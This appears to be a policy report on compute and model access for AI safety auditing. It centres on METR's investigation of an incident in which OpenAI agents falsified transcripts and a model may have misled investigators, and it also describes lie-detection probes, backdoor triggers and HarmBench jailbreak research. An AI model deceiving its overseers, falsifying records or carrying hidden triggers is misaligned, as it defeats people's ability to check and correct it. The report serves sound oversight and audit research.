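Independent compute might have helped the investigators check GPT-5.6 Sol's work. The model had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it misled them. It also made mistakes that they missed for some time. A second opinion from another developer's open-weight model, running on chips that OpenAI did not control, would have been useful. But OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its premises, and a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

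The investigators could not query HPIM. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it either. With access to the model, the investigators could have rerun the test with one change, such as telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, to see whether the agents still falsified them. Repeating the full test would take a great deal of compute, since OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents, many for days.

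Finding out which part of HPIM's training caused the behaviour could take even more computing power, because the surest test is to repeat some of the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that investigations trace such incidents back to their causes in training, and that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months. Chips might then become the main constraint, but only after OpenAI had given investigators access to the model and its training records.

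### Levels of access

A company can show outsiders far more than a model's replies without handing over the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model.

1. Black-box access covers the model's replies and sometimes its written reasoning. The company may also supply a version without the usual refusals and filters.
2. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, or some of its activations.
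3. White-box access covers all the activations and lets evaluators fine-tune the model. It also includes gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a parameter would alter the output.

Evaluators may also need information about the model, such as what data the company trained it on, how its safeguards work and how it did in the company's own tests. And they need time. Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

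The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a model far more capable than its predecessors might call for white-box access and comprehensive information. The access METR's investigators had does not fit neatly on this scale, because they had over a thousand unredacted transcripts and long conversations with nine OpenAI researchers but not even black-box access to the main model.

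Black-box tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one, because the evaluators may not have found the right prompt or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Fine-tuning the model can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and access to its activations helps evaluators search for inputs that defeat its safeguards.

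The experimental evidence for this is suggestive but thin. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, while the team that could only send prompts did not. However, the paper also cites a comparison of lie detectors in which those that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

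### Why companies resist

Companies worry first about trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from the token probabilities it returned. Outsiders have also extracted training data from commercial models and used models' replies to train cheaper imitations. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Access also raises privacy concerns, since training data and usage records can contain personal information. Supervising visitors takes up skilled employees' time.

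Some of these objections would also apply to the black-box access that companies already sell to the public. Giving the same access to a few vetted evaluators adds little risk of copying. The objections are stronger against deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage those risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. They are more cautious about technical methods that would let an evaluator run tests on a model without seeing it. These methods are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

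OpenAI's conduct supports them to some extent. It showed METR's investigators a large amount of confidential material on its premises and protected its secrets mainly by controlling what they published. As a result, the public sees less of the evidence than the investigators did.

### Three simulated audits

If a company refuses deeper access, auditors may be able to compensate with more data or more compute. Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating three kinds of audit, training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job in each. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see (access), how many queries the auditor could make (data), and how many parameters the probe had (compute). Then they looked for combinations that worked equally well. For example, if a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries,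 an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must work out | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's response to a different input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
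| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three internal layers | Prediction, raw score, then three internal layers | Reply text, token probabilities, then activations at six depths |
| Number of queries | 4 to 100 for each estimate | 1 to 1,400 for each model | 100 to 3,000 for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness audit, the level of access to the model mattered less than the number of queries or the size of the probe. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because anyone who sees enough of the model's outputs can estimate the gap from them. With 100 queries and a large probe, predictions alone gave a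 quite accurate estimate.

Goyal and colleagues scored the other two audits by how often a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.50, and a perfect probe scores 1.

In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer swaps the model's real response for its response to a similar input that gives the opposite prediction. Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50, and neither larger probes nor more queries improved that. On average, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the result by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. With this added access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

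Lie detection is the closest of the three to what investigators of a frontier model would want to do. Activations from the layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score rose to 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

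Data could therefore replace some access to the model, though on average not all of it, and the amount varied by model. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could fully make up for missing activations. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of one model might get it wrong for another.

These scores are for the kind of lie Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on, in which a system prompt told the model to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one setting, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often lowered the scores. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction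 to lie. Investigators of an incident like the July attack are unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of the deception they are looking for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure. The score may be even lower for a model that deceives in a new way.

Their trade-off charts also make the probes look better than they are. Each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor could not know in advance which run would do best.

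### What the probes leave out

"Compute" in this study means the number of parameters in the probe, and the probes are tiny. Training the largest lie detector would take an H100 well under a second at the speed assumed earlier. A single Gemma Scope autoencoder with 131,000 features has thousands of times as many parameters as that detector. Anyone with a laptop could train these probes, so the finding that larger ones add little is almost no evidence about whether auditors need a cluster.

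Running the audited model takes far more computation than training the probe. If the average transcript has 500 tokens, passing 5,000 of them through Llama 70B takes

2 × (7 × 10^10) × 5,000 × 500 ≈ 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about 15 minutes of H100 time. Goyal and colleagues count queries as data. But somebody has to pay for the chips that answer each one, so their results on data are in some ways better evidence about compute grants than their results on compute. Those results are encouraging for outsiders with shallow access, who gained the most from extra transcripts.

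Even so, 15 minutes is very little. Other kinds of audit need a cluster, such as those that train autoencoders for every layer, run thousands of agents for days, or retrain a model to find out where a behaviour came from. Goyal and colleagues simulated none of these, and they acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can get deeper access by working inside a company for long periods. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on such "embedded evaluation". OpenAI's November agreement with four evaluators would remove several of the limits that METR's investigators faced. Both arrangements are made with the companies being evaluated, and publication remains contentious. Goyal and colleagues cite an October Reuters report on a "fight over what gets made public".

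They also describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators who see a lot and many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. An embedded evaluator relies on the company for data, permission to publish, and probably compute. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's credits and model for its analysis. A public fund could make evaluators a little less dependent by giving them their own compute, but it would not give them access to a company's models.

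Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, based largely on how much an auditor has to take on trust. METR, for example, had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

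### The FRONTIER Act

Some critics don't want outside investigations to depend on invitations. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the LessWrong forum, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as America's transport accident investigators, by law if necessary.

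The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would partly address this. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Because the definition depends on training rather than release, it could cover an unreleased model such as HPIM if its training used enough computation.

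The bill would require annual audits by licensed outside organisations and prompt reports of incidents, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable. The bill does not prescribe a testing method, which Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of auditing, supports. That leaves room for methods to improve, but it also makes the value of an audit depend on how much the auditors could make a company show them. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

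In September, OpenAI backed the audit requirement but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That month LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal in late November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

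An annual audit would assess whether a company's precautions are adequate in general, whereas METR's investigators were trying to reconstruct, after an accident, what particular agents had done over a few days. Reconstructing events requires complete records and an investigator free to pursue whatever they find in them.

### Small stand-ins for closed models

To get round the problem of access to large models, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that the law require any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months, with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data and then on the large model's outputs (distillation). Outsiders could examine and modify it as they liked. A service like NDIF could host it, and donated chips would become more useful for studying the companies'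 own models.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, including $70,000 for 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training. This looks too low, because at the H100 speed used earlier, 5,700 hours is enough to train such a model on only about 170 billion tokens, and companies train frontier models on trillions. The proposal requires the analog to use the same data, which might mean 10 trillion tokens. That would take 340,000 H100-hours, or about $4 million at the price they assume, which a frontier company could still easily afford.

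The proposal also depends on findings from small models holding for large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. Researchers found a change to the activations of a model with half a billion parameters that stopped the trigger from working. After they adapted the change to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger worked less than 5% of the time, down from nearly 100%. In another experiment, changes developed on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had the expected effects on one with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The method may still work across that gap, but these experiments do not show it. An analog might also be too small to organise hundreds of other agents.

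Analogs would also add to the supply of capable open-weight models. A company with a trillion-parameter model might have to publish a model of up to 50 billion parameters trained to imitate it, and anyone could then cheaply remove the smaller model's safeguards. Upadhyay and colleagues would give the company up to three months to run a required security check before publishing. Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits do not carry this risk, because the model stays with its owner.

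The idea comes from four employees of Martian, an AI company, and no government appears to have adopted it. It would not have helped METR's investigators with HPIM, because the duty to publish an analog begins when a company releases a model. OpenAI had told the investigators that HPIM was a research model it never intended to put into production.

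## The Center for AI Safety cluster: compute reserved for safety research

Donated chips cannot give outsiders access to a closed model, but the donor can decide what kind of research the chips are used for. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lends its cluster only for safety research and rejects projects that would make AI systems more capable in general.

In late 2025, the cluster had 256 A100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, in 32 rented machines of eight chips each, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so running all 256 for a year provides the equivalent of about 750,000 H100-hours, or 10^24 FLOP. Renting that much compute would cost about $4.2 million at the 2024 price. The whole cluster could repeat Gemma Scope in about three weeks but would need 19 years to train GPT-4.

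### The rules

To use the cluster, a researcher describes a specific project, which staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) approve or reject. Under CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*, the project's leader can add up to four collaborators and must ask permission for more. Access lasts until one of the next two reviews, which take place around February, June and October, just after the submission deadlines of three big machine-learning conferences. At each review, the leader must send CAIS an update or lose access. A team that needs longer can apply for an extension, which staff judge on the new proposal and what the team has produced with the cluster so far.

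Users face temporary or permanent suspension if CAIS catches them using the chips for anything outside the approved research. No job may run for more than 48 hours without staff approval, but approved projects have no limit on total GPU-hours. Scheduling software allocates the chips, giving lower priority to large jobs and to groups that have already used a lot of computing time.

The 48-hour limit probably exists to keep the queue moving, and it would not by itself prevent a dangerous training run. Training software can save its progress, so a user can stop after 48 hours and carry on in a new job. But the limit does make a long run conspicuous. A biological model at the 10^23 FLOP threshold in President Biden's revoked order takes 70,000 H100-hours, which on this cluster comes to

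70,000 × 3 ÷ 256 ≈ 820 hours.

That is 18 jobs in a row, each using every chip, while the other research groups wait. (The Center for AI Safety has said that about 20 laboratories use the cluster.) Staff would surely notice, but they would have much more trouble spotting someone who spent three hours fine-tuning a small open-weight model.

CAIS sets its conditions by the purpose of the research, whereas Heim and Anderljung's sketch for the NAIRR set stricter conditions for larger allocations. A rule about purpose covers a three-hour job as well as a three-week one, which is an advantage because removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute. But purpose is hard to check. NDIF's software only lets users examine and alter a model, while researchers on the CAIS cluster log in and run their own code. Unless staff monitor the jobs, they learn what a team did mainly from its updates and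 papers. CAIS therefore relies heavily on trust, which is fairly safe with established academics who have reputations to lose.

Reserved compute can also free up other compute for capability research. A laboratory with four GPUs of its own might move its safety experiments to the cluster and use the four GPUs for capability research. The laboratory would then be doing more capability research than before, even though none of it ran on CAIS's chips.

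The project rules applied in November 2025, but the process for getting access has changed several times. In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was taking no applications, and its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* page had a notice that places were primarily for professors. By September it was accepting new outside applicants only if they held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. In July 2026 the CAIS *Getting Started* page told project leaders to contact an administrator and did not mention Schmidt Sciences. The CAIS *Work overview* still advertised free access for researchers in November 2026. The cluster therefore appears to be open, with staff approving users, but it is unclear whether applicants still need a Schmidt grant or whether all the details of the 2025 rules still apply.

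Under the Schmidt restriction, Schmidt Sciences did much of the selection. It chose 27 projects for its AI Safety Science programme and offered them compute from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. This spares CAIS from reviewing many applications, but it also excludes people whose ideas Schmidt Sciences did not fund, including those who needed compute but not money.

### What researchers did with it

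By the end of 2024, about 350 researchers had used the cluster and produced 109 papers, 77 of them in that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). Other papers had cited them more than 4,000 times. If the cluster had 256 chips throughout 2024 and kept them all busy, each of the 77 papers used an average of

256 × 8,760 ÷ 77 ≈ 29,000 A100-hours.

That much computing would take ten months on four A100s, and four GPUs is what the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could typically use. The true average must be lower, since some chips will have stood idle and some hours will have gone to projects that led to no paper. Even so, the estimate suggests that the cluster let people run experiments they would otherwise have had to shrink or drop.

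The number of papers is a poor measure of what the cluster added to safety research, because some authors would have found chips elsewhere and others may have needed few. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, is an author of several of the papers, so part of the output is CAIS's own research.

One of the supported papers, by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, describes a lie detector for language models. They define lying as making a false statement despite demonstrably knowing the truth, as a model might when instructed to spread misinformation. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed set of unrelated questions and uses the answers to classify the earlier statement. The Center for AI Safety describes the detector as highly accurate and surprisingly general.

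The method needs only the model's replies, so an auditor with black-box access could use it. It is therefore a useful complement to the probes that Goyal and colleagues tested, most of which worked best with activations. It may not generalize well, though, because those probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. The auditor must also be able to question the model, which METR's investigators could not do with HPIM.

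Alexander Pan and colleagues built MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of how ethically AI agents behave in complex environments. Its 13 measures include whether an agent deceives, seeks power and follows ethical rules. The researchers measured ethical behaviour separately from the rewards an agent earns so that they could study the trade-off between the two. If both were combined into one score, a more capable agent might score higher without behaving more ethically. Separate measures let researchers check whether a training method makes an agent less deceptive at the same level of reward.

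A third supported paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, studies the inside of a model from the top down. Researchers start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the pattern of activations that accompanies it. Sparse autoencoders find patterns first, and researchers then work out which concepts they match. The top-down method should take far less compute, since there is only one pattern to find, but it will not reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

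Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, who worked on NDIF, and Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who worked on Gemma Scope 2, are also among the researchers who wrote papers with the cluster's support. Compute grants may help partly by giving people practice with large models, though these three might well have got that practice elsewhere.

HarmBench, another project the cluster supported, is a standard way of comparing automated methods for making models misbehave. CAIS reports that the American and British AI safety institutes relied on it when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model from Anthropic, before release. This is one good sign that people with power over AI companies have used the cluster's research. It is a step towards premise 3, but it does not establish that Anthropic changed anything as a result.

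### Publishing weaknesses

Some of the supported research exposed weaknesses in the safeguards of existing models. Whether publishing such findings helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A company that hosts its own model can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the fix at once, but nobody can fix copies of an open-weight model already downloaded. Publication may still help developers improve the next model and warn governments not to rely on the current one's safeguards. CAIS reports that one such finding came up in the AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organised in Congress.

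The risk of publishing an attack also depends on whether attackers would have found it themselves. If it takes few resources and uses well-known methods, they would probably have found it soon, and withholding it would mainly leave the public with false confidence. If finding it took a cluster and unusual skill, the paper may give attackers something they could not have produced, and the donated compute is partly responsible. Researchers can reduce the danger by telling the developer first and by describing the weakness without releasing a working tool. CAIS's project rules do not require either step, and they probably should.

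The same kind of research has also produced defences. According to CAIS, the HarmBench team introduced a training method that beat earlier defences. CAIS also developed "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. It says that defeating them took 20,000 attempts in a contest with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes. However, an attacker with a downloaded model can automate that many attempts. Publishing this research after warning the developer probably favours defenders for hosted models, but the balance is much closer for open-weight models.

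### Where safety research ends

CAIS excludes research that improves general capabilities, including research that improves safety only by improving general capabilities. It defines these capabilities as things like accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems.

Suppose a team wants to make a language model more accurate on medical questions. The model would give less dangerous advice, but CAIS would refuse the project because the safety gain comes entirely from accuracy. This is sensible if AI companies will pay for accuracy anyway, since a charity can do more good where companies have less reason to spend. In practice, safety work is hard to separate from capability work, partly because, as CAIS itself has argued, scores on most safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

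One safety project that comes close to work on dangerous capabilities is led by Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Kang is assessing how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks and creating benchmarks to measure this, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Schmidt Sciences funds the work and arranged for compute from the Center for AI Safety.

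The case for calling this safety research is strong. Governments and companies need to know when a model becomes able to break into other people's systems, and running a benchmark does not change the model. But developers can also train on a benchmark. If it has realistic tasks and an automatic way to check whether an agent succeeded, it has most of what they need to train agents by trial and error, so Kang's work might help somebody train an agent that is better at hacking.

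CAIS staff have to judge a project like this from its proposal, before it has results. They can ask whether the team will train models or only test them, whether it will publish the tasks, and whether developers already have similar tests. Kang's project looks acceptable on the first question because its stated purpose is measurement. It also looks acceptable on the third, because OpenAI was already testing agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym in July 2026, so another benchmark probably adds little to what companies can do. Publishing every task would be harder to defend than publishing the scores.

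The definition of general capabilities also has a gap. Hacking is hardly a typical task, so the exclusion might not cover a project that made models better only at hacking. Staff could still reject such a project because it had nothing to do with safety, and presumably would. But the exclusion as worded guards against speeding up AI in general and does little to prevent work on particular dangerous skills.

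CAIS seems to have interpreted "safety" fairly broadly. It supported Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. This finding is useful both for working out what a model knows and for making models reason better. CAIS also supported Yizheng Chen and colleagues, who assembled a large dataset of vulnerable software code to study how well AI can detect the flaws. Detecting flaws is a capability that helps defenders, but attackers want it too. Staff may have approved these projects under earlier rules.

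CAIS's project rules do not cover a safety method that later proves commercially useful. Staff could refuse to extend the project, but anyone can use the method once the team has published it. Commercial use is not always a problem, though. One paper that the cluster supported in 2024 is about unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. A company might use it to remove instructions for making a weapon, or private data that the law requires it to remove, and neither use makes the model better at typical tasks.

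A method that made models follow instructions more faithfully would be harder to judge. It would reduce unintended behaviour, but it would also improve the product, and the revenue could pay for larger models. No committee could reliably predict which effect would be bigger. An exclusion like CAIS's can keep out projects whose main purpose is to advance capabilities, but the projects it admits may still advance them.

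### Who chooses when a company pays

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At the 2024 rental price, $50 million a year would buy about 9 million H100-hours, 12 times what CAIS's 256 chips can supply. Most of the compute is for the wider British safety and security research community. An unspecified share will support Imperial College London and two research laboratories, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London).

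Nvidia did not say in its announcement who will choose the projects. Its only stated condition is that the compute be used for research on the safety and security of agents, which it appears to interpret more loosely than CAIS would. SOFAIR explores new open-source AI architectures, and BOLD works on systems that learn and adapt alongside people. Both could do valuable safety research, but a better architecture improves capability almost by definition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI capability and safety "must advance together", while CAIS tries to advance only safety.

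The pledge is also good business for Nvidia. It will pay for chip time at British cloud companies in its partner programme, and those companies may spend some of the money on Nvidia chips. Some of the research will use Nvidia's security software, OpenShell, which could be useful if the researchers are free to publish any faults they find.

Nvidia's money is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask than what answers they give. Nvidia has no obvious reason to suppress a finding that AI agents deceive their users, and it stands to gain from safety methods that need a lot of chips. It has more to lose from research on limiting the size of training runs or building controls into the chips themselves. A researcher who hopes for more compute next year may avoid those subjects without anyone at Nvidia asking. A programme that depended on Nvidia might also hesitate to hold a workshop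 like the one CAIS held in 2024 on the governance and security of AI chips, which was attended by 14 professors who specialise in hardware security.

The pledge is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen. Nvidia has not finalized the cloud providers, technical design or commercial terms, and it warns investors that the value and timing of the donation could differ from its expectations. It could still let an independent panel choose the projects and give up any say over publication.

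The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) kept donors further from funding decisions in its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act in line with human values. UK AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 recipients. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. But according to Schmidt Sciences, another backer, government bodies lead the project with guidance from an expert advisory board. Each project can receive up to $1.3 million, plus compute. The $1.3 million alone would rent 230,000 H100-hours, five times what Gemma Scope used, though many recipients will presumably need staff more than chips. OpenAI could still exert some pressure by threatening to leave, but the project had over £15 million before OpenAI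 joined.

Such a separation does not always last. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid for an AI Safety Fund whose aims include independent evaluation of AI models. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

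A donor can also fund a research group instead of a specific project. The foundation Good Ventures awarded about $2.6 million over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, to buy compute (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025). The only stated restriction is that the research relate to AI safety. This arrangement suits research that changes direction every few weeks, and a donor may be able to judge a group's record better than a proposal. However, it doesn't help newcomers, and it lets the laboratory decide what counts as safety research.

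## FlashAttention, DPO and s1: academic work that advanced capability

The Center for AI Safety refuses capability work on its cluster, but general compute programmes for academics seldom refuse it. Critics therefore expect these general programmes to speed up capability more than safety. Three results from groups led by Stanford researchers seem to support this view. FlashAttention (2022) made the central operation in language models faster. Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) simplified the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The s1 paper (2025) trained a model to reason through competition mathematics using 1,000 examples.

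### FlashAttention

Language models use an operation called attention to relate each token to other tokens in the text. For a text of N tokens, the model computes three matrices, Q, K and V, with one row per token, and then

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV.

S holds a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each row of S into positive weights that add up to 1, which form the matching row of P. Each row of the output O is an average of the rows of V, weighted by the matching row of P. For a text of N tokens, S and P each have N² entries, so doubling the length of the text quadruples their size.

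A GPU has a large main memory and a small, much faster one next to its arithmetic units. On an A100, the small memory is about ten times as fast, but it holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processors. Standard software wrote S to the main memory, read it back to compute P, then wrote P to the main memory and read it back too. The arithmetic units spent much of this time waiting for data.

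Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, split the matrices into blocks small enough for the fast memory. The difficulty is that the softmax needs the sum of a whole row, and a block contains only part of one. Their program therefore keeps two numbers for each row, the largest score so far (m) and a running sum (ℓ). When it combines two blocks, it computes

m = max(m₁, m₂), ℓ = e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂

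and rescales the partial output to match. Training also needs S and P a second time, to work out how to adjust the parameters, and the program recomputes them instead of storing them.

FlashAttention produces the same result as ordinary attention. It does more arithmetic but runs faster because it moves less data through main memory. In one test on an A100, it did 13% more operations but moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3, and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The gain over a whole training run depends on the comparison. Dao and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on eight A100s in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using Hugging Face's software and 4.7 using Nvidia's. They beat Nvidia's speed record for training another model, BERT, by only 15%. Using less memory also let them train on texts four times as long.

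PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, has included a version of FlashAttention since 2023. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports a typical speed-up of two to three times. Stanford's cloud-credit programmes with Google and Microsoft helped support the original research, so donated compute probably contributed to it.

### Direct preference optimization

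A newly trained language model only continues text. To make it a helpful assistant, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model to score replies based on these comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make the language model produce replies with high scores. This procedure requires several models, involves generating new text throughout training, and is often unstable.

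Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref for the model before this training. The usual procedure maximises the reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from π_ref. The model that does this best is

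π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

A standard model of human choice says that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons by minimising

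−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, and σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has made the preferred reply 100 times likelier and the rejected one 100 times less likely. The expression in the outer brackets is then 0.1 × ln(10,000) ≈ 0.92, which corresponds to a 72% chance that a person prefers y_w. Training pushes hardest on the pairs the model currently gets wrong.

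Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models provided part of the compute, and the experiments probably needed little. One of them trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of 170,000 pairs of replies. If each reply and its prompt came to 300 tokens, and the original model had to process them as well, one pass through the data would take

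8 × (2.8 × 10^9) × 170,000 × 2 × 300 ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP,

or under two H100-hours. Meta later used DPO to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly 70 times the size of the largest model in the original experiments. The method has also reached textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

DPO is hard to classify as safety or capability work. Its dialogue data came from Anthropic's collection of "helpful and harmless" conversations, and a developer can use DPO to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the same method can train a model toward anything people prefer, including better code and clearer summaries.

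### s1

OpenAI's o1, previewed in 2024, solved harder problems than earlier models by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the behaviour.

1. They collected 59,029 questions, many of them from mathematics competitions, and had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
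2. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that either of two existing models could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. They selected 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those 1,000.

An automatic grader marked only 54% of the answers in the final set as correct, so the model may have learned how to work through problems more than it learned new mathematics.

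The researchers also controlled how long the model reasoned. When it was about to stop, their software blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistake. In one example, it corrected its count of the r's in "raspberry" from two to three.

The original Qwen model scored 26.7% on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition. Fine-tuning raised this to 50.0%, and the "Wait" technique raised it to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The o1 preview scored 44.6% and the full version 74.4%. On postgraduate science questions, s1 scored 59.6%, well behind the o1 preview's 73.3%. Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores comes largely from cutting the reasoning short, which makes the model worse. Models like o1 learn during training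 to improve by reasoning for longer.

The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s (about 7 H100-hours, or $39 at the 2024 rental price). Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes some 2.5 million H100-hours for a model of this size. The researchers mostly drew out an ability that Alibaba and Google had already paid to develop.

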